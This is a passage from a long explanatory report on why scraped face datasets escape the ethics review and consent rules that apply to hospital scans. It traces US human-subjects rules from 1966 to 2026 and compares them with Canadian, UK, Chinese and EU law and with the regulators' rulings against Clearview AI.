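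People who build derived datasets can also process the photographs in ways the original creators never proposed. To build Racial Faces in the Wild, a dataset for testing software for bias, researchers ran MS-Celeb-1M photographs through commercial software that estimated each person's race, then sorted the people into four groups. Nobody had asked the people pictured about being in the original dataset or about having a program assign them a race.

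Licences did little to limit this. Microsoft allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 18 collections of code that included networks trained on it and carried licences permitting commercial use. In an online discussion of whether a dataset's terms also apply to networks trained on it, one person wrote that more or less everyone assumes they don't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

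Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* reports only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But the two teams searched differently, and a direct search of GitHub had found no such projects, so the later count could easily have missed some.

Even if researchers are using MS-Celeb-1M less, they have mostly replaced it with other photographs from the web. WebFace260M appeared two years after the withdrawals and, even after cleaning, has 20 times as many people as MS-Celeb-1M. A 2026 study of face embeddings still used part of it to train networks. Synthetic faces are becoming more common, but they still depend on real photographs. There are also datasets whose subjects agreed to take part, but these have not replaced the scraped ones.

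### Patients' faces under the other system

Hospitals also photograph faces. Radiotherapy clinics, for example, routinely photograph each patient at registration. Researchers who reuse these pictures generally go through the same ethics review process as those who reuse scans. Some projects combine the pictures with faces from the web.

The clearest example is FaceAge, which estimates how old a person looks to help predict how long cancer patients will live. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (*FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, 2025) trained it on 56,304 pictures from IMDb–Wiki, a public dataset of people with entries in the film database IMDb or on Wikipedia. They tested it on another public dataset, then applied it to photographs of 6,196 cancer patients in the Netherlands and the United States.

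On average, the patients looked 4.79 years older than they were. In the largest group, looking ten years older was associated with a 15% higher risk of death at any given time, after the team adjusted for age, sex and type of cancer. The effect was modest, but adding FaceAge to clinical information helped doctors predict which patients near the end of life would survive six months.

Ethics boards at the hospitals and at Maastricht University approved the study. The Dutch patients had consented to the collection of their data. The Harvard team used old photographs, and its boards waived consent. The paper mentions neither consent nor a waiver for the training pictures, and describes them only as coming from public datasets available for non-commercial academic research.

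Anyone can download the training pictures from the web, but the patients' photographs must stay with the hospitals because of the review boards' conditions and "privacy concerns regarding face photographs of patients".

FaceAge is a useful comparison because the same researchers used both groups of pictures for the same project, with money from the same funders, including the NIH. Both groups are ordinary face photographs. So the difference in how they were treated can't come from the funding, or from medical researchers being more careful than computer scientists.

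There is still one good reason to keep the patients' records under tighter security. Their photographs came with diagnoses, treatment records and survival times, so a leak could reveal that somebody had terminal cancer. The IMDb–Wiki pictures came mainly with ages, many of which were already public. But this difference doesn't explain why the paper needed to account for the patients' consent but not for that of the people whose faces trained the software.

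The possible harms also extend beyond the patients. Bontempi and colleagues warn that insurers could use software like theirs to decide from a photograph whom to insure. That would affect people in neither group, and keeping the hospital pictures private would not prevent it.

Other medical studies have combined patients' photographs with faces from existing datasets. For *Identification of the Facial Features of Patients With Cancer*, a team at a cancer hospital in Beijing trained software to tell patients' faces from those of people without cancer. The 8,124 non-patient faces came from MegaAge, a dataset of Asian faces labelled by age. The hospital's ethics committee approved the study and did not require the patients' consent. The researchers asked neither group for consent, although some of the patients were small children.

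GestaltMatcher, which suggests diagnoses of rare genetic disorders from a patient's face, was also trained first on CASIA-WebFace, a set of photographs of 10,575 people from IMDb, and then on pictures of patients. A network that can already tell thousands of faces apart needs fewer examples of a rare disorder, which may affect only a few hundred people in the world.

The jaw surgery study *Assessment of Perceived Facial Age Changes Following Orthognathic Surgery Using Artificial Intelligence* had approval from a Turkish university's ethics committee and written consent from all participants. The team removed names and patient numbers before running the photographs through a commercial age-estimation program, but declined to call the photographs anonymous because a recognisable face can identify someone by itself.

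The table below compares the FaceAge patients with the best-known face datasets.

| Pictures | Source | Who reviewed the project | Consent | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET | Photography sessions | Ethics committee | Yes | On application | Became a standard research set |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Web | No board required | No | Open | Withdrawn in 2019, but copies remain |
| Diversity in Faces | Flickr | No board required | No | On request | Lawsuits |
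| MegaFace | Flickr | Unclear, pictures already public | No | Research terms | Reached companies and police |
| Brainwash | Café webcam | Unclear, pictures already public | None reported | Open | Withdrawn in 2019 |
| Duke MTMC | Campus cameras | University board, whose conditions the team broke | No | Open | Withdrawn in 2019, but copies remain |
| NIST tests | Visa photographs and mugshots | NIST's research office | None reported | NIST keeps the pictures | Testing continues |
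| FaceAge patients | Hospital photographs | Hospital and university boards | Yes in Maastricht, waived at Harvard | Hospitals keep the pictures | Photographs remain private |

NIST, which had no ethics board's approval, and the FaceAge team, which did, both kept their pictures and released only the results. Neither set spread. Duke had a board's approval but still lost control of its footage. Whether pictures spread seems to depend more on who can copy them than on whether a board reviewed the project first, though a board can insist on limits on copying, as the Harvard and Maastricht boards did.

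### Patient photographs in a web dataset

Hospital photographs can also end up on the web, where they lose the protection they had. In September 2022 a Californian artist known as Lapine searched LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images that developers use to train image generators. She found two photographs of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file.

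She told the news site Ars Technica that she had signed a form allowing the doctor to use the pictures, but not for a dataset. The doctor died in 2018, and she suspected that the photographs left the practice after that. Ars Technica then found thousands of similar patient photographs in LAION-5B. Some may have come from medical articles whose subjects had agreed to publication, but the captions are unlikely to show which ones.

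LAION-5B contains links to images rather than copies, so somebody else must have put Lapine's photographs online first. The software that assembled the list could not detect that they came from a medical file. If a researcher had asked the doctor's practice for the same two pictures, HIPAA would have required her permission, a board's waiver or the removal of her face. Once the pictures were on a public website, a researcher could download them without any of these.

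## Why do the rules turn on where data come from?

Lapine's medical photographs lost their protection once they were public. The idea that public information needs no review entered the US rules in January 1981, when officials wanted to spare historians, pollsters and people who observe crowds from boards designed for medical experiments. Federal agencies kept the idea in 2017, when they knew far more about what people can do with public data, so the age of the rules only partly explains why public data escape review.

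### Boards designed for medicine

*How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) traces American review boards to the boom in medical experiments after the Second World War. In the late 1950s, a researcher fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled. A few years later, an NIH-funded cancer researcher injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for consent.

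From 1966 the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, gave research grants only if the researcher's colleagues had reviewed the plan. Dael Wolfle, who had helped write the recommendation behind this policy, later said it was never meant for research using surveys, questionnaires or "record materials", which could not do the same kind of harm. NIH's director, James Shannon, was more worried about psychologists who asked insecure people about their sex lives. Both men were thinking about what a researcher might do to somebody face to face. By the end of the year the policy covered the social sciences too.

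In July 1972 a reporter revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had watched the effects of syphilis on 399 African American men for forty years without offering them treatment. Congress began debating new laws, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the forerunner of HHS, feared losing control of its research to a separate agency. HEW rushed out regulations in May 1974. Weeks later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions to have review boards if they wanted HEW research grants.

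The Act covered "biomedical and behavioral research". In an interview for IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill*, Schrag complains that nobody defined "behavioral research". The senators had mainly been worried about attempts to modify people's behaviour in prisons and mental hospitals, which have little in common with training software on photographs.

The 1974 regulations had no exemptions, according to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*. They applied to people "at risk", meaning those whom the research might injure physically, psychologically or socially. That test did not depend on whether the information was private.

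### A missing word

The Act also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which worked until 1978. Its best-known product, *The Belmont Report* (1979), opens with the trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In it, the commission set out three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and tried to separate research from ordinary medical practice.

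*Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) argues that this separation made sense for doctors. Patients trust a doctor to act in their interest, so they need to know when the doctor also has another goal. An engineer who downloads strangers' photographs never had such a relationship with them.

The commission looked for evidence of harm outside medicine and found little. Of the 2,039 projects it surveyed, three had a reported breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed someone. This supports the view that such research was fairly safe at the time, although the survey would have missed any harm that nobody noticed.

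In its *Report and Recommendations* (1978) on review boards, the commission proposed that someone should count as a human subject if an investigator obtained data through contact with them or obtained "identifiable private information" about them. HEW (1979) then published draft rules that followed most of the commission's advice but left out the word "private", so obtaining any identifiable information about someone was enough to make them a human subject.

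HEW also offered two lists of possible exemptions and asked the public to choose. Both lists exempted research on documents and records only if the researchers could not reasonably identify the people concerned. Neither list mentioned whether the records were public.

A laboratory that collected named photographs from newspapers would therefore have had human subjects and no exemption. The draft would have applied even if HEW had not paid for the project, as long as the institution received HEW money for other research on people. HEW probably did not intend to protect people in newspaper photographs, but the draft's wording would have covered them.

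The people pictured might still not have been asked for consent. The commission had recommended letting review boards waive consent for studies of records if the research was important enough to justify the invasion of privacy and the people's interests were adequately protected.

### The social scientists object

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the campaign against the draft. In 1975 the university's review board had told one of his colleagues not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. Pool considered this kind of review an attack on free speech.

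Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's ethics board, joined the campaign. He accepted that social research could humiliate people or expose their secrets, but thought a free society had to live with that risk, as it does with investigative journalism. He proposed that research on legally competent people should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on their person, or withholding something they needed or were used to having. Twelve scholarly and education associations had endorsed the proposal by November 1979.

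HEW's staff also disagreed among themselves. The department's lawyers thought most surveys were harmless and that reviewing them wasted boards' time. Its health agencies replied that people could lose their jobs or their credit if their answers leaked. They also argued that someone independent should check whether research was ethically acceptable, apart from the risk of harm. People who commented on the two lists preferred the lawyers' version by about five to one.

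In the final rule, HHS (1981) put "private" back into the definition. It expected this to free nearly all library research on politics, literature and history, as well as observation of "behavior on the streets or in crowds".

HHS also added public sources to the exemption for existing records. Fewer than twenty people had commented on that exemption, and the critics among them were worried about confidentiality. HHS called the addition a clarification, but it allowed researchers using public records to keep people's names and still be exempt. HHS thought other federal, state and local laws, which it did not name, were enough to protect privacy when research used only existing information.

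The same rule covered only research that HHS conducted or funded, because the department's lawyers had found no clear authority in the Act to regulate other research. As a result, a company that pays for its own face dataset has no federal duty to submit it to a review board.

Politics also affected the result. Ronald Reagan had just won the presidency on a promise to cut regulation, and Charles McCarthy, the official in charge of the rules, presented them to both the outgoing and incoming administrations as a cut. McCarthy admitted in 2004 that they weren't less strict, "but they looked like they were because we wrote some exceptions". Schrag's account reflects his opposition to board review of most social research, but McCarthy's admission is hard to dismiss.

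In June 1991 the Federal Register published the version of the rules that other agencies adopted, which became the Common Rule. A committee chaired by McCarthy had prepared it without public hearings. The committee narrowed the exemption for surveys and interviews but kept the 1981 definition of a human subject.

The table shows what each version would have meant for a federally funded laboratory that collected named photographs from newspapers without contacting anyone.

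| Version | Are the people pictured human subjects? | Could the laboratory claim an exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 rules | Only if the research might injure them | No, there were none |
| 1979 draft | Yes, because the information identifies them | No, unless nobody could reasonably identify them |
| 1981 rules | No, because the information is not private | Yes, for public sources, but it wouldn't need one |
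| 1991 Common Rule | No, for the same reason | Same as in 1981 |
| 2018 requirements | No, for the same reason | Same, and the photographs no longer have to exist when the project starts |

### What the drafters assumed

The 1981 rules make sense if research can harm people only through contact with them or by breaking a confidence. HHS knew of "very little evidence of any risk other than possible breach of confidentiality" in surveys and observation. A face dataset involves neither, because the people pictured never met the researcher or told the researcher anything in confidence.

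The emphasis on contact also lets people divide a project so that no board reviews the part that affects participants. In a study published in 2014, Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts shown to nearly 700,000 users to see whether it affected their mood. A Cornell University researcher helped to analyse the results. According to Metcalf and Crawford, Cornell's board approved his part because the data already existed. Facebook ran the experiment itself and, as a private company, did not need a board's approval.

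Another assumption is that a study uses one dataset, so a reviewer can tell whether anyone is identifiable from that dataset alone. SACHRP considered this appropriate when researchers analysed data in isolation. Metcalf and Crawford give an example of how it fails. In 2013 New York City's taxi commission released records of 173 million journeys with the drivers' licence numbers disguised. People soon reversed the disguise and could work out drivers' incomes. One analyst matched journeys to celebrity blogs to track well-known actors. Another guessed which drivers were devout Muslims by looking at who stopped at prayer times.

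The data were poorly disguised, so better technique would have prevented some of this. But people could still have combined the journeys with celebrity blogs, which supplied the names.

The drafters also assumed that public information could do no further harm. In 2016 a team tried to identify the anonymous artist Banksy by comparing the locations of his artworks with addresses linked to a man a newspaper had already named. The team searched electoral rolls for the man's old addresses and his wife's. It wrote that it respected the family's privacy and had therefore used only public data. It also said that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study.

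The map was harmful even though each address on it was harmless by itself. Building a face dataset similarly brings together one person's scattered photographs. But Metcalf and Crawford chose striking cases, which don't show how often research on public data harms anyone.

The last assumption is that the risks of research fall on the people studied. This fits a drug trial, where the patient takes the drug, but it fits face recognition poorly because the finished software is used on people who were never in the training set.

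### Why boards leave surveillance out

The National Commission advised that boards weighing a study's risks against its benefits should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. HHS agreed in 1981 and told boards to consider only what might result from carrying out the research, not its long-range effects on public policy. A few commenters found this provision unclear and wanted HHS to delete it.

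The restriction has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a board could block a study of school busing because its members disliked the policy that might follow.

A project like Duke's filming of students shows its effect on face recognition. A board can ask whether the footage is secure, who will get copies and whether it might embarrass a student, because these risks come from carrying out the research. If a government later uses the software to track a minority, the harm comes from applying what the researchers learned and falls mostly on people who weren't in the study. On the usual reading, the board has to ignore that harm.

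The board can still count the benefits to society. For example, it could count helping to find lost children as a benefit of the project, but not count helping to find protesters as a risk. SACHRP objects to this imbalance and points out that consent forms have it too, since they must describe reasonably expected benefits to other people but only the risks to the subject.

A board might argue that surveillance is not a "long-range" effect when a military agency is paying for the software and plans to use it soon. SACHRP expects most boards to read the restriction more broadly. A board that accepted the argument would still have to explain how harm to people outside the study counts as a risk to subjects.

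The same restriction applies to hospital research. A board reviewing FaceAge could ask how the hospitals would protect patients' photographs, but it would probably have to ignore the chance that insurers would use such software to turn people away. So the restriction doesn't explain why scans get more review than face photographs. But it does mean that even if boards reviewed more face datasets, the main worry about those datasets would go mostly unexamined.

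### The promise to look again

HHS began the last major revision of the rules in 2011 and published a full proposal in September 2015. The proposal would have put most research on public data in a new category of "excluded" research, which would get no review. Metcalf and Crawford warned that this would remove the last formal point at which anyone could ask whether such data was harmless.

The agencies dropped both the new category and a plan for standard privacy safeguards from the final rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2017. Most of the activities they had wanted to exclude became exempt or fell outside the definition of research. The change made little practical difference to a team scraping public photographs.

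The agencies wrote that the volume of research data, and the ways people could use it to identify individuals, were not "even imaginable" when they first adopted the Common Rule. They also acknowledged that the main danger in reusing data is that information gets out, which can do significant harm.

To keep up with such changes, the revised rule requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and every four years after that. They must also assess which technologies can make information identifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service. Face recognition is an obvious candidate. If the agencies decided that it makes an intact head scan identifiable, a laboratory could no longer argue that the scan is anonymous until somebody runs the software on it.

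The agencies were due to re-examine the definition at least twice by the end of 2026, whether the first year is counted from the rule's publication in 2017 or from January 2019, when compliance became mandatory. In October 2022, SACHRP called a re-examination "overdue" and urged the health secretary to carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's overview of April 2026 describes the duty and the criticism of the current definition, but mentions no completed re-examination. The unchanged wording doesn't prove that the agencies did nothing, because they could have reviewed the definition and decided to keep it.

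Re-examining the definition would do little for people in scraped datasets, because most of their photographs aren't private. A stricter definition would bring more hospital scans under review but still leave out the web photographs, so the gap between the two would grow.

### Are the rules just too old?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that nobody in 1981 could have foreseen a program that collects millions of faces, so a rule written for library research came to cover scraped photographs.

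When the agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they kept the exemption for public information and even extended it to information that doesn't exist yet when a project begins. They can't have been unaware of the problem. By then the first big set of web faces had been available for ten years, Facebook had trained DeepFace on its users' photographs, and Microsoft had published MS-Celeb-1M. The agencies had also heard objections. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, a project sponsored by the National Science Foundation, told HHS in its *Letter on Proposed Changes to the Common Rule* that it was concerned about the consequences for data science. Metcalf and Crawford were both involved with the council, so their article and the letter are not independent warnings.

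### Was the aim to protect free inquiry?

Another explanation is that the gap is the downside of letting people study public life without permission. The history partly supports this. Commenters told HHS that requiring approval before research violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. HHS answered that its definition of research did not violate researchers' rights because the rules exempted work with little or no risk. The exemptions were therefore partly a reply to the free-speech argument.

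But HHS said it exempted this research mainly because it thought the risk was low and wanted boards to spend their time on dangerous projects. It gave no free-speech reason for adding public sources to the records exemption.

The campaigners also had different work in mind. Pool wanted to protect people who ask questions and read documents, and a historian could fairly object to needing a board's approval to quote an old newspaper. Building a tool to recognise strangers is further from speech than that work, although publishing an explanation of how the tool works is just as close to it.

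Pattullo's formula would probably have exempted a face dataset of adults from review, since scraping involves no deceit or physical intrusion. It would not have exempted a dataset that included children, because children are not legally competent. The rule HHS adopted for public records has no such limit. Protecting free inquiry explains why the rules exempt public information, but not why the exemption is so broad.

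### Did computer scientists lack a tradition of review?

Metcalf and Crawford note that computer science, applied mathematics and statistics had little contact with ethics boards. Researchers in these fields saw themselves as working on systems, and treated data about people as material for testing those systems. Boards mostly accepted this view. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society adds that the assumption that computing is neutral has become harder to defend as computer science moves closer to the study of people.

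This helps explain why so few people in the field objected. Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, the same year that Crawford, who worked at Microsoft Research, warned in print against treating public data as harmless. Conference reviewers kept accepting papers based on the withdrawn Duke footage.

Early face datasets such as FERET and JAFFE had both ethics committee review and consent. Consent became rare after researchers started downloading photographs instead of taking them, which suggests that how they obtained the images mattered more than their training.

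FaceAge points the same way, because a single team treated its hospital photographs and its web photographs differently.

### Do gatekeepers make the difference?

The best-supported explanation is that researchers need a hospital to release its scans but can scrape face images without anyone's help. The exemption for existing records was never much stricter for hospital data. Since 1981 it has also covered researchers who copy information from medical records without identifiers. Strangers can't simply take the scans because a hospital holds them, and HIPAA restricts what the hospital can do with them.

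If the rules depend on where data come from, medical images would lose their protection once they leave the hospital. That happened to Duke University's public breast scans, the dental images on Kaggle and Lapine's photographs. The pictures were still medical, but researchers or developers no longer had to ask a hospital or doctor for them.

Face photographs should also be safer when someone controls them, and the visa pictures that NIST does not share are consistent with this. But one well-run agency isn't much evidence, and the café that controlled its own camera still streamed video of its customers to the web.

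Control over data is much less likely to lead to ethics review when the holder has no legal duties attached to it. Facebook controlled access to its users' photographs, but the Common Rule did not require it to seek a board's approval before training DeepFace on them. A hospital using its patients' portraits for the same kind of research would need their authorisation or a waiver, even if it funded the work itself.

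## Do other countries and other laws protect faces better?

Other countries and laws often protect faces better, at least on paper. Canadian universities need an ethics board's approval for much of the web research that doesn't require it under US rules, and the European Union and Illinois restrict measuring people's faces, even from public photographs. But these laws protect people better against finished search tools than against training sets, and they have proved hard to enforce against companies abroad.

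### Canada's narrower exemption

Universities in Canada, and the hospitals affiliated with them, follow the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, a national policy on research with people. Every institution that can receive money from any of three federal research agencies has to follow it in all its research on people, including unfunded projects, according to the official interpretations in the Panel's *Scope*. A company that builds a face dataset doesn't have to follow it, though some organisations outside the system have chosen to.

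Like the Common Rule, the policy exempts public information from review, but on stricter terms. A project can skip review if it relies only on information that is legally protected and made public under a specific law, such as court judgments, or on information in the public domain where the people concerned have "no reasonable expectation of privacy". The US exemption for publicly available information doesn't have that privacy condition.

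The condition matters a lot for photographs. The Panel on Research Ethics points out in *Does Research Using Social Media Platforms Require Research Ethics Board Review?* that people may share family photographs in a technically public post without expecting strangers to scrutinise them. It also tells boards to consider whether pictures show anyone besides the person who posted them, and most people in MegaFace had not posted the pictures they appeared in. Researchers must also obey each platform's terms of use, and the panel mentions that Facebook and Instagram limit scraping.

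Celebrities get less protection. The panel says, for example, that a study of videos that Olympic athletes have posted to hundreds of thousands of followers would not need review. A team that collected only press photographs of film stars could similarly argue that its study doesn't need review.

A team building a face dataset would still have to deal with Canada's rule on data linkage. Combining information from different sources can make people identifiable in new ways, so it needs review even if all the information is public. The panel's example is a researcher who compares anonymous Reddit posts with comments on other sites to find matching writing styles. WebFace260M combined names from two databases with pictures from a search engine, which looks a lot like linkage. A team could reply that the search engine had already connected the names with the pictures, but a Canadian researcher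 who is in doubt has to ask the ethics board, which has the final say on exemptions.

Canada also differs in requiring review for research on private data that was released without permission, because the original expectation of privacy remains. Under this rule, Lapine's medical photographs would still have counted as private after they appeared on the web.

Filming people in public is exempt only if the researchers don't interfere, the people can't reasonably expect privacy, and the published results don't identify anyone. The Colorado team that photographed students from an office window would have trouble meeting the last condition if it released the pictures, because the dataset was made to test face recognition.

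Canadian rules are stricter about hospital scans too. The policy exempts anonymous information only if it never had identifiers attached, so a scan whose header once contained a patient's name doesn't qualify, even if someone has since removed every identifier. Reusing de-identified scans from a research repository therefore generally needs review, as the Panel on Research Ethics confirms. Under American rules, an engineer using the same scans without access to the key linking them to patients would not be doing human subjects research.

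Canada narrows the gap by reviewing more of both kinds of data. But boards can still approve the reuse of identifiable information without asking people if, among other conditions, the research needs that information and asking would be impossible or impracticable, as it might well be for a scraped face dataset. And a computer scientist who assumes that web pictures are free to use may never contact the board.

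### Rules written for health research

In the UK, national ethics committees mainly review research connected with health and social care. The Health Research Authority and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set out the system in the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect on 28 April. The committees review research involving people who use services that the UK health departments are responsible for, research in the National Health Service (NHS) and some social care settings, and any other research that the law requires them to review.

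Software trained on NHS scans can fall within this system because of where the scans came from. A computer science department that scrapes faces from the web is outside it, so the UK has little need for a public data exemption. The department's university may have its own ethics committee, depending on the policies of the university and its funders.

Not every reuse of NHS records needs ethics committee review either. The arrangements that the new policy replaced generally excluded research that used only information already collected during normal care, as long as the research team couldn't identify the patients. Some data services add their own requirements. Under OpenSAFELY's *Research Ethics Compliance Policy*, all research in this NHS England data service must meet NHS England's ethics requirements, but audits and service evaluations don't need review.

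UK committees have a slightly broader task than American ones because they consider how researchers will protect the interests of the general public as well as participants. That might let a committee ask who will use a face-analysis tool, a question that the Common Rule's limit on considering long-range effects discourages. But the committees don't investigate whether what applicants tell them is true, so they would not necessarily discover a departure from the plan like the one at Duke.

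The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, has no exemption for public data. Last revised in October 2024, it requires researchers to get consent to collect, store and reuse identifiable or re-identifiable data. If getting consent is impossible or impracticable, an ethics committee must approve the reuse first. The word "re-identifiable" fits an intact head scan better than the American definition does, because it covers a scan that somebody could match to a person but hasn't yet.

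However, the declaration covers only medical research and isn't a law. It would apply to FaceAge, perhaps including the web photographs used for training, but not to software that unlocks phones.

China comes closest to repeating the US exemption, but it excludes research that involves sensitive personal information or commercial interests. In February 2023, the National Health Commission and three other Chinese agencies issued measures on the ethics review of life science and medical research. Article 32 lets researchers skip review if they use legally obtained public data, or data from watching public behaviour without interfering, as long as the research does not harm anyone.

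China's Personal Information Protection Law lists biometric and medical information as sensitive, along with any personal information about children under 14. A medical team that measures faces in public photographs would therefore struggle to use the exemption. A team that sells its software would face a second obstacle because it has a commercial interest.

These measures don't cover most face recognition, because it is neither medicine nor life science. A broader set of Chinese measures on the ethics of science and technology, in force since December 2023, covers technology projects that use personal data, including projects run by companies. It has no general exemption for public data. It probably comes closest to requiring an ethics committee to review a company's face dataset, though the company may use a committee it set up itself.

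### When a photograph becomes biometric data

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about any living person who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. A named photograph on a public website is therefore personal data, and whoever collects it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The law applies whether a government grant or a company paid for the work.

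The GDPR covers a photograph that the Common Rule excludes because it isn't private. But the GDPR doesn't generally require anyone outside the project to approve the work in advance. The organisation decides for itself which legal basis it has, sometimes after a written risk assessment, and a regulator may disagree years later.

Stricter rules forbid the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A chest X-ray linked to a patient is health data from the start. A face photograph is not automatically biometric data, because the definition requires "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms identification. A holiday picture in an album is ordinary personal data, but if software turns it into an embedding that can pick out the same person elsewhere, the embedding is biometric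 data.

It's less clear how this applies to training, because the law's wording supports two readings. A face recogniser computes an embedding for every photograph in its training set. The engineers could argue that their purpose is to improve the network, not to identify the people pictured. A regulator could answer that training consists of telling those people apart, and that the law can apply even if nobody learns their names.

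If the stricter rules do apply, developers have three main ways to justify the work:

- The people have given explicit consent.
- They have "manifestly" made the data public themselves.
- The work is scientific research, and EU or national law permits it with suitable safeguards.

The public-data exception is narrow. It doesn't cover a picture that a friend posted, since the person pictured didn't publish it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has advised police forces that publishing a photograph of yourself isn't the same as publishing the biometric data that software can extract from it. If regulators applied that reasoning to training sets, the exception would be of little use to anyone who scrapes faces.

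The research exception is more promising, but it depends partly on national law, so laboratories in France and Germany may have different duties. It also requires safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the research allows, but doing this in a face dataset still leaves the faces visible.

Hospital researchers can use the same exception, and the GDPR treats further use of data for research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting it. Researchers also don't have to contact each patient if that would take disproportionate effort. Patients, like people in a scraped face dataset, may therefore hear nothing from researchers.

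In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the people. The ruling has made coded scans easier to share, and it is close to the American position on them. It helps face datasets less, because a recipient can search for a clear face online.

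### What the proposed changes would do

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal did not change anybody's rights, because the European Parliament and member state governments have to agree on any new text.

The Commission wanted the law to say that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else can. This would mostly help researchers who use coded medical data. In February 2026 the EU's privacy regulators urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they thought went further than the court's ruling.

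Another change would allow some use of special-category data in developing AI, but the exception is meant for data collected by accident. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting special-category data and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. A team training a general chatbot might collect a few medical details unintentionally, but a team training a face recogniser collects faces on purpose and could hardly meet the requirement to avoid them.

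The proposal also has an exception for confirming someone's identity when that person alone controls the biometric data or the means of verification. This would cover a phone that stores its owner's face data on the device, but not a search through millions of strangers' faces.

### Does the AI Act ban face datasets?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

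The ban probably doesn't cover most modern training sets. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission said that it doesn't apply to databases used only to train or test models if nobody identifies the people in them. The law is aimed at databases that software searches to find a match for a face.

However, the same files can serve as both a training set and a gallery. MS-Celeb-1M sorted its photographs by name, so anyone could compare a stranger's picture with them and get a name back. A developer could make the ban less likely to apply by numbering the folders instead of naming them, but that would protect people very little if each picture came with a link to its original page, as in MegaFace.

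WebFace260M searched for 4 million names, so its makers could also say that their scraping was targeted, though that would be a stretch for such a long list. University teams have a further defence, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

### Permits for health data

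The EU is building a separate system for medical records under its European Health Data Space regulation. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but most of the rules on secondary use won't apply until March 2029. From then on, researchers can apply to a national health data access body for records from hospitals and other holders of health data. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms.

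If the body grants a permit, the researcher works with the data in a secure computing environment and can take out only results that don't identify anyone. The data come without identifiers unless the researcher shows a need for coded personal records. The researcher may not try to re-identify patients. The researcher doesn't need patients' consent, but patients can opt out without giving a reason.

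Applicants to the access body, which isn't an ethics board, also need ethics approval where national law requires it. The permit system goes further than American boards can in one respect, because it bans using the data to make decisions that harm people, including refusing them insurance or charging them more. FaceAge's developers were worried about this kind of misuse. The ban clearly covers the patients' records, but it's less certain that it would cover an insurer who later used software trained on them.

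These duties depend on who holds the data and whether it concerns health, so they don't cover scraped portraits. The EU will soon have a dedicated permit system for scans but nothing similar for face photographs, which may widen the gap in prior review even though the GDPR covers both.

### The rulings against Clearview AI

The clearest test of these laws involves Clearview AI, the American company that sells face searches to police. It has copied tens of billions of photographs from the web and computed an embedding for each face. Privacy regulators in several countries have found this illegal:

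| Regulator | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying |

The regulators rejected the idea that the photographs were free to use because they were public. The French authority found that people who put a picture online don't reasonably expect a company to feed it into a search system for police. It found no valid legal basis for the database and ordered Clearview to delete French residents' data.

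The GDPR is hard to enforce against Clearview, which has no office in the EU and has maintained that the law doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that Clearview had ignored the fines, which total about €96 million across the EU. A criminal case could at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

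In the UK, Clearview appealed its fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the law didn't cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that the UK regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal.

Canada's privacy commissioners also found against Clearview, in 2021, and a court in British Columbia upheld an order against it in December 2024. In May 2025 an Alberta judge upheld the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the photographs. But the judge also ruled that Alberta's exception for publicly available information was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, because the law required consent for much ordinary use of the internet, including by search engines. That second ruling resembles the argument that American social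 scientists made in the 1970s against reviewing research on public information.

These rulings give only limited guidance on training sets. Clearview used its pictures as a gallery and returned links that could identify the person in a photograph. A laboratory that trains a network and then deletes the pictures intrudes less on each person. The regulators' reasoning about public photographs would still count against the laboratory, but they did not apply it to an ordinary academic dataset in these cases.

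### Illinois requires consent for face geometry

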